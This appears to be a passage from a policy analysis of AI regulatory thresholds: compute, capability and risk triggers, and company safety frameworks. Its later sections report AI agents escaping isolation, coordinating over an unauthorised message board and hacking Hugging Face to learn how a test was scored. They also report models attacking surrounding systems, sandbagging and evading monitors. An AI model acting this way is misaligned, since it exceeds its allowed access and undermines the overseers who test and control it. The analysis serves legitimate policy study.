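If the 2023 model was dangerous enough to need regulating, the 2026 model is too, but its training compute is only an eighth of the threshold. To keep covering the same capability, the Commission would have to lower the threshold to 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP and then deal with many more models.

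People who want the Commission to raise the line want the law to apply only to the few most advanced models. Those models use more compute each year, so the line has to rise to exclude the rest. The two sides can agree on all the facts about efficiency and still disagree about which way to move the line, because the choice depends on whether a given capability stays dangerous. The line should fall if an old model can still help someone make a biological weapon, but it can safely rise if old models turn out to be harmless or if banks and hospitals learn to defend themselves against anything those models can do.

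The Commission could raise the compute threshold so that the presumption covers only the newest models, and designate smaller models that prove dangerous. But it would first have to find those smaller models, because their makers would no longer have to notify it.

### Getting the capability without the training run

Developers can also use less training compute by building on earlier work or by letting a model compute for longer when it answers. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate how much compute each technique saves.

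| Technique | What the developer does | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing a model | Trains a new model with the help of an existing one, for instance on its answers (distillation) | Up to about 90% |
| Expanding a model | Enlarges a trained model and continues training | 20–76% |
| Longer answers | Uses 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation for each answer | About 99% |

They warn that these figures come from experiments that were not designed to measure the savings. But savings this large would matter, because in the last row, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, below both thresholds, could perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP.

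If an ordinary answer costs one cent, one that takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation costs $1 to $10. A company with millions of users could not afford this for every question, but a criminal looking for one serious flaw in a bank's software could. A training threshold is therefore a better guide to how a model will perform in everyday use than to what a determined person could do with it.

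Part of the 2024 case for using training compute is also weaker now. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main training run because later fine-tuning usually added around 1% to the total. They did not expect later improvements to let a model catch up with one trained on many times more compute. Companies have since released "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI declined to estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 from its test scores, because the extra computation o1 uses when answering may change how test scores relate to training compute.

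European law closes some of these gaps. Under a recital of the AI Act, the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data counts towards the total. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, the Commission's guidelines require a developer who distils a large model into a smaller one to count the compute used to train the original as well. But a company that distils somebody else's model may be unable to do this, because the owner usually keeps the figure secret.

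The guidelines also leave a gap for companies that modify existing models. Such a company normally takes on the original developer's legal duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model was trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a third is 3 × 10²⁵, so a company could use 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify it without taking on those duties. Training a new model with the same amount of compute would put that model well above the systemic-risk threshold. The guidelines are not binding and call for case-by-case judgement, so the Commission could treat such a company differently.

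### Small firms and the size of the developer

Falling costs also lead critics to complain that fixed thresholds will eventually cover small firms. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $70 million in 2024. If chips keep improving at the same rate, it will cost about $10 million in 2030, which many start-ups could raise. The Center for Data Innovation calls the resulting burden a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk.

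The complaint is fair for a law that imposes expensive duties and gives firms no way to contest them. It is weaker against the EU's law, because a small firm whose model is far less capable than the leading ones can rebut the presumption. Preparing its case should cost the firm much less than a full programme of safety tests.

Lawmakers could instead regulate developers by their size, measured by revenue or by spending on AI research. A large company would have to manage risk across everything it builds, including distilled models and models it only uses internally, and it could not avoid the law by training a model just below a compute threshold. Small firms would be exempt however cheap computation became. Inspectors can check revenue from a company's accounts, and revenue changes more slowly than training methods.

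But revenue is a poor measure of hazard. A new laboratory with $2 billion from investors and $40 million in revenue could train one of the world's most capable models, while a large retailer with a chatbot for customer complaints would be far above any revenue threshold. A threshold based on AI research spending would be better because it would cover the laboratory and probably exclude the retailer. It would still miss a small firm that cheaply distilled a dangerous model and released it for anyone to download.

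SB 53 uses both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, and revenue matters only for developers that cross the compute threshold. A retailer below the compute threshold is therefore not covered, whatever its revenue, while a laboratory above it has only the lighter duties until its revenue passes $500 million. *Trust but Verify* treats which companies the law should cover as an open question for California. Replacing the revenue test with a spending test would help, because a company can build a dangerous model long before earning anything from it.

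A company's size can be a useful measure of its ability to pay for safety work. But a chemical plant with little revenue must still take precautions when it stores chlorine, and a small AI developer should still have some duties if its model proves dangerous.

### Compute as a kind of tonnage

Training compute is more like the amount of chlorine at a plant than the toxic properties behind the chemical cut-offs. Both amounts are easy to check, but neither measures how likely an accident is.

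Training compute is a worse measure of potential harm than tonnage is for chemicals. A small stock of chlorine limits the damage from a leak, but a low training compute figure does not limit what a model can do. Anyone who copies a model's parameters can also run it on any suitable computer and pass it on, so the harm can spread without another training run, much as a gene drive can spread without further releases.

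The European directive on chemical sites sets different thresholds for different substances, while most AI laws set one compute threshold for all models. The 2023 executive order was an exception because it set a lower threshold for models trained on biological data. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether this made sense, because researchers know less about how biological models improve with compute, and because these models are cheap enough that many developers could cross a low threshold.

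Training compute is a crude measure, so it is better suited to screening models or creating a presumption than to a ban, where each false positive does far more harm. In the invented example of the regulator, a cut-off made sense under expected value only if the chance of catastrophe was above 7.4%. Epoch AI found 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and none has caused a catastrophe. If each had independently had a 7.4% chance of causing one, the chance of seeing none would have been only about 8%.

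This is evidence against a ban at 10²⁵, but it is weak evidence about much larger models. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle *Challenger* flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. A model trained with a thousand times as much compute as GPT-4 would also differ from existing models far more than one shuttle flight differs from the next.

### Would a hard cap be justified?

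A hard cap would prohibit training a model with more than a set amount of compute, say 10²⁷ FLOP. Its supporters can argue that a model could cause harm before tests show it is dangerous. Developers cannot predict exactly which abilities a much larger model will have, so they have to train it before they can test it. Thieves could then copy it, or it might evade its developer's control during the tests. If the harm has no known limit, the assessment itself could lead to ruin, so a rule of avoiding ruin calls for a cut-off. Compute is the only suitable measure, because regulators can know it in advance. A cap above every existing model would not take away anything people already use.

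This argument does not require an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe, and it withstands the usual objection that compute is a crude measure. If even a few of the models above the cap could cause unlimited harm, and nobody can tell which ones before training them, it may be worth prohibiting some harmless models as well.

Rising efficiency is a more serious problem. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, then after five years a fixed cap of 10²⁷ would allow models as capable as those that needed 3.2 × 10²⁸ at the start. To prevent this, the regulator would have to halve the cap every year. The next table shows the effect of doing so, with costs based on Heim and Koessler's prices.

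| | Cap needed to hold capability fixed | Cost of training a model at the cap |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10²⁷ FLOP | $700 million |
| After 5 years | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | $4.2 million |
| After 10 years | 9.8 × 10²³ | $25,000 |

At first, the regulator would have to watch only the few organisations that can spend $700 million on a single training run, but ten years later it would have to watch everyone with $25,000. Efficiency might improve more slowly under a cap, because some improvements come from experience with very large models, but developers who could not build bigger models would also have a stronger reason to look for better methods. A cap can therefore delay more capable models, perhaps by several years, but it cannot limit capability permanently unless governments also restrict research into efficiency.

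Developers could also shift spending from training to longer answers. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP could match one trained with about 10²⁹ if it used 100 to 1,000 times as much computation per answer. Regulators would find this harder to detect than the substitution of one chemical for another, because a count of training operations would not include the extra computation.

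A cap in one country would also do little to limit models trained in another. Very large training runs need so many chips that several governments acting together could probably detect most of them, at least at first. These governments would have to agree on a cap and then keep lowering it. The European Commission, acting alone, had not changed its own threshold in the two years after the AI Act came into force.

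Supporters of a cap also have to consider its worst possible outcome. More capable models might help to stop an epidemic or find the software flaws that weaker models already help criminals to exploit. If going without more capable models could cause losses as large as building them could, maximin does not favour the cap.

These objections are stronger against a permanent cap than a temporary one. A temporary cap set above the compute used to train any existing model could be justified if developers were close to building something they could not contain and needed a few years to learn how to contain it. Supporters would have to say what the time was for and what evidence would end the cap.

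A presumption that applied before training would keep most of the benefit. A developer could start a run above 10²⁷ FLOP only after showing that it could protect the model from theft, keep it contained, and stop at set points to test it. Laboratory rules for gene drives similarly require researchers to get their containment approved before they make the organism. Heim and Koessler also accept precautions based on compute alone, as long as developers can drop them if the model proves safe. No current AI law requires permission to train a model. The EU comes closest, because a company must notify the Commission once it knows that a model will exceed the EU's compute threshold, but the company does not have to wait for an answer. If permission were required, compute would determine only who had to apply, and whether training could continue would depend on the capabilities found in testing.

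## Dangerous capability as the trigger in AI rules

Developers can test an AI model for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a known biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computers. A rule with a capability threshold applies once a model has such an ability. This threshold is the closest equivalent in AI rules to toxicity in chemical law, because it concerns the harm a model could do rather than how likely anyone is to use it that way.

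### How a capability differs from toxicity

Arsenic is equally toxic in every laboratory, but what an AI model can do depends partly on the software around it, even though its parameters are fixed once training ends. A model that can only write text may be able to explain how to break into a network, while the same model with a tool for running commands may be able to break in. Better instructions, more time to work on an answer and further training can also improve its performance.

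Testers therefore have to work hard to find out the most a model can do. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, acknowledges in the public log of changes to its safety policy that some of its early tests left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step. It thought this was unlikely to have hidden much. But a regulator who sees only a low score cannot tell whether the model lacks the capability or the test failed to detect it.

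Some thresholds also depend on the world outside the model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the lower of two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. The higher threshold for hacking refers to well-defended ("hardened") targets. If their owners fixed enough flaws, an unchanged model could drop below the threshold. A chemical assessor would treat such defences as part of exposure.

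Unlike a rat in a toxicology study, a model may also behave differently because it can tell that someone is testing it. It might do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or follow rules that it would break in real use.

### The company frameworks and the European tiers

In May 2024, 16 AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul to define thresholds for intolerable risks, as Raman and colleagues recount. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares three early company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All three call for tests that try to bring out a model's full abilities, and all three set conditions under which the company would stop development.

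OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. A danger is listed only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The company does not have to estimate a probability at this stage, but the plausibility requirement excludes far-fetched disasters, much as Gardiner's condition about realistic outcomes does.

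Each category has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. In Doe and colleagues' terms, this is a graded hazard class, which is more informative than a single class for all dangerous models.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". The third version, published in September 2025, added one for models that could manipulate people's beliefs on a large scale. It also extended some safety reviews to unreleased models that the company uses widely in-house.

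Companies can use the EU's Code of Practice (2025) to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. Those that sign it must define "systemic risk tiers" for each such risk. They must base the tiers on capabilities but may add estimates of risk. At least one tier must be above anything the model has reached, so that the company decides in advance what to do next. A company may continue developing or selling the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It must also say who is responsible for managing them, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how to divide that work. Each company chooses its own tiers, so two companies could test similar models and reach different decisions.

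Anthropic has changed its policy the most. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy around a published list of safety goals and regular "Risk Reports", which estimate the risk from all its deployed models. The July 2026 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), keeps both and also provides for outside review of the reports.

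In its paper *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI welcomes the added transparency but notes that the reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. GovAI prefers honesty about Anthropic's constraints to promises the company would not keep, but worries that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Competition had already affected OpenAI's policy. Fortune (2025) reported that the company might release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Each company could then truthfully argue that its own release added little danger, even as the number of people with access to such models grew.

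### One threshold from start to finish

In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra became the company's first model to reach a Critical threshold. The table follows it through each step.

| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| Threat scenario | An attacker, perhaps acting alone, uses a model to hack military or industrial systems |
| Threshold | The model can develop attacks on unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal |
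| Evaluation | Automated tests, then attacks on a browser and an operating system under expert supervision |
| First finding, 7 August | OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold |
| Final finding, 1 September | Astra had reached it |
| Safeguards | Isolation and monitoring during development, trained refusals, and limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities |
| Release | 3 September |

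According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100% on a public test of its ability to exploit known software flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, Astra built an attack that took effect when a browser opened a file, escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer.

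The safeguards had to cover both malicious users and harmful actions by the model itself. In tests with "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would still have about an even chance of getting at least one answer in eight attempts, and a better chance with more. OpenAI therefore also uses separate software to detect misuse and is stricter with accounts it considers risky.

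Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI was supposed to halt development of a model at the Critical threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards. ailabwatch had pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company had not yet worked out those safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), in August the company paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. It released Astra 27 days after the first finding.

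A company cannot write every safeguard before it knows what a model will do. But OpenAI wrote the standard while it had a valuable model waiting for release, then judged for itself that the model had met it. The halt therefore worked as a presumption against release that OpenAI could overturn by its own judgment, although it looked like a cut-off. OpenAI told the government about the delay voluntarily, according to a White House official cited in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

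### What the tests can show

A working cyberattack is strong evidence that a model can hack. Positive test results are weaker evidence in biology, because testers cannot let a model help someone make a real weapon, so they have to use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory work. A model might answer such questions well and still be of little use to an amateur who lacks practical skills.

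Negative test results are weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of breaking out of its test environment each time it runs. Testers who run it 100 times have a 90% chance of seeing no breakout. If a company later runs 1,200 copies once each, there is a 70% chance that at least one breaks out.

The same caution applies to OpenAI's tests of whether a model would attack the surrounding computer systems instead of doing its task. Sol tried to in 56% of one set of tests, and Astra never did. This is good evidence that Astra is less likely than Sol to attempt such attacks, but it cannot establish that Astra's true rate is zero.

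Testers often check a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows. It judged that other methods cannot yet fully replace this check. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model Astra is also harder to monitor and could underperform in tests without its monitors noticing. Researchers had pushed Astra to evade the monitors, so the result shows that it can hide an ability but not that it has chosen to do so.

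Companies have started to act on inconclusive results. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It had already decided to write a report on sabotage risks for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model reached the threshold. OpenAI likewise tightened its controls when it could not rule out that Astra had crossed its threshold. Both companies effectively presumed their models were dangerous until they had better evidence. This approach will produce more false positives, but in Astra's case further tests confirmed the suspicion within 25 days.

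Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes a model or the software around it. They recommend that findings state the conditions on which they depend and lapse when those conditions change. For example, a regulator could require a new test when a model gets a powerful new tool, even if nobody has retrained the model.

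### Capability thresholds or risk thresholds?

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, argue that risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds because they directly state how much risk is too much. But risk estimates are less reliable than capability tests. They therefore recommend that companies define a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and base most decisions on the capability thresholds. They think governments have the most legitimate claim to decide how much risk is acceptable.

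Suppose a government will accept at most one additional biological attack in 1,000 years as a result of a model's help. If 20 people a year would attempt an attack, and the model raises each one's chance of success by *u*, it adds 20*u* attacks a year, so

20*u* ≤ 1/1,000, or *u* ≤ 1/20,000

If 2,000 people a year would attempt an attack, *u* can be no more than one in two million. Testers can study how much a model helps volunteers with particular tasks, but not how many people would attempt an attack. No practical trial could detect an improvement as small as one in 20,000.

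A company will therefore choose a cruder capability threshold, such as whether novices can complete certain laboratory steps with the model's help. Raman and colleagues note that capability thresholds can contain an unstated judgement about how much risk is tolerable. Here that judgement includes a guess about the number of attackers. Defining a risk threshold first at least lets other people see the guess and dispute it.

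Work in 2025 and 2026, including SaferAI's models of cyberattacks and Anthropic's Risk Reports, has made risk estimates more detailed but has not shown that they are accurate for catastrophes. Capability tests have meanwhile become harder to interpret, so their advantage over risk estimates has shrunk. The recommendation to rely mainly on capabilities still holds, especially for hacking, where a successful hack in a test proves that the model has the ability. The recommendation is weaker where experts have to interpret ambiguous scores.

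### The restriction on Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could find and repair flaws in their own software. Anthropic based the restriction on what the model could do, without waiting for someone to misuse it.

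In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. The practical improvement in finding flaws was less clear. Exploiting known flaws is dangerous when owners are slow to repair them, so the restriction could have been reasonable even if some descriptions of the model were exaggerated.

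The seven months are also a rough estimate of how long such a restriction can help. If Anthropic's competitors stayed on the earlier trend, one of them would have a similar model by about November. Until then, the organisations with access could use the model to repair their systems while attackers had nothing comparable.

Anthropic ended the general restriction on models of this class sooner than that, releasing Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. So for about two months, some defenders had the new abilities and ordinary users did not. People lost much less this way than they would have under a ban. But Anthropic chose which organisations got access, and any it left out would have had to defend themselves without the model.

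### Harm before release

The Mythos restriction applied to release, but a model can do harm before it is released. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 took part in the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored. According to OpenAI's technical report, quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), the model with the broadest confirmed role was one that the company used only for internal research.

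The test meant to measure the hazard released it, as a field trial of a gene drive might. OpenAI's High threshold for hacking called for safeguards against misuse before a model's release, and against misbehaviour by the model itself before large-scale internal use. A test of a research model may count as neither release nor large-scale internal use. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring focused on the activities it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model used tools.

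OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. It now monitors all tests and reinforcement learning (training by reward) in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

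By November, OpenAI could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The count starts at the instruction, so damage may continue for longer if nobody notices it. Isolating the model is better protection against an attack that takes only minutes.

Compute can trigger duties before training, but developers also need to test for dangerous abilities during training and before any internal use of the model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company regards a full "safety case", a documented argument like those for aircraft or nuclear plants, as a goal it has not yet reached.

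Outsiders also need to see what happens before release. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces that METR and three other organisations will examine the company's models and safeguards from inside. The arrangement is voluntary. It is less clear whether the AI Act applies to a model that never leaves the company, though Andrš argues that developers cannot assume it doesn't.

### Amodei's proposals and the Anthropic bill

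In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down and let outside evaluators confirm that their safety work was done. Constantin (2026) objected in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that much of what Amodei described was already EU law. But EU law does not require developers to wait for approval before continuing training.

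In October, news emerged of a bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), registered evaluators would periodically assess developers and their most advanced models. Evaluators who found an "imminent" risk of a listed kind would have to tell the US Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The department could then ask a judge to suspend the model's release or use.

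The judge could do so if there was a "foreseeable, imminent risk" that the model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. This is a risk threshold, although the judge would decide how likely "foreseeable" harm has to be.

Critics said the bill would let technology companies decide how many deaths are acceptable. People could make that complaint about any numerical limit on harm, and the bill's limits are far lower than the thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The word "imminent" is a bigger problem because it would require proof that a disaster was close. When OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, it had good reason to tighten its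 security, but a government lawyer might not have been able to prove that. The bill would therefore be least useful when the danger is large but nobody can justify an estimate of its probability.

The evaluators might also lack independence, since the companies they assess could pay them. The bill would forbid payment that depends on the result, but an evaluator might still hope for repeat business. The bill would also override some state rules on disclosure, incident reports and outside evaluation. If it passed, developers might be required to provide less of the evidence that a judge would need.

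Amodei went further in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training as well as release. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. His plan would address the Hugging Face problem better than the bill because it also covers harm that begins before release. The waiting period would depend only on a large increase in capability, not on the probability of harm.

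David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The suspicion is reasonable when a leading company helps write rules that its smaller competitors would have to follow, but Anthropic's possible benefit does not make the danger less real. Lawmakers could reduce the risk of capture by choosing the evaluators themselves and applying the expensive duties only to models with dangerous capabilities.

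A different objection is that waiting achieves little if only one company does it. Anthropic said in November that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A law requiring all developers to wait might achieve more, but developers in other countries could continue.

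### Duties that do not need a probability

A regulator who cannot estimate the probability of a catastrophe can still work out how much a duty would have to reduce that probability to justify its cost. Suppose the possible loss is $200 billion, and a company spends $250 million running a model with tools. Monitoring at 20% of that spending would cost $50 million. The other costs below are invented.

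| Duty after a capability finding | Cost | Reduction in probability that justifies the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Report the finding to the regulator | $1 million | 1 in 200,000 |
| Monitor the model | $50 million | 1 in 4,000 |
| Limit access to vetted users for three months | $1 billion | 1 in 200 |
| Never release the model | $20 billion | 1 in 10 |

Once tests have shown that a model can attack many well-defended systems, few people could be confident that the risk is too low to justify requiring reporting or monitoring. The finding also justifies requiring the developer to isolate the model during tests and protect it from theft. It can justify an outside evaluation too, which may show whether the safeguards work. Because these duties cost relatively little, a regulator can impose them even if the developer just cannot rule out the capability.

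Limiting access for a few months is harder to justify on the finding alone, because the burden is greater and some people who must wait would use the model for medicine or defence. The delay makes sense when the developer has not yet shown that its safeguards work, or when defenders can use the time to repair their systems, as with Mythos. The regulator should set an end date or say what evidence would end the restriction.

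A regulator can also order a pause in training or testing if a model has a dangerous capability and the developer cannot contain it. Inspectors do not need to calculate the chance of a disaster to check whether the test computers have an unapproved route to the internet. The developer can resume when it has closed the route.

The capability finding alone would not justify a permanent ban. Using the table's figures, a ban would have to reduce the chance of a $200 billion loss by ten percentage points, and people who disagree about the probability of that loss will disagree about whether a ban would do so. If the possible loss were 100 times as large, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points would be enough, but a ban might also prevent the model from averting a loss of that size.
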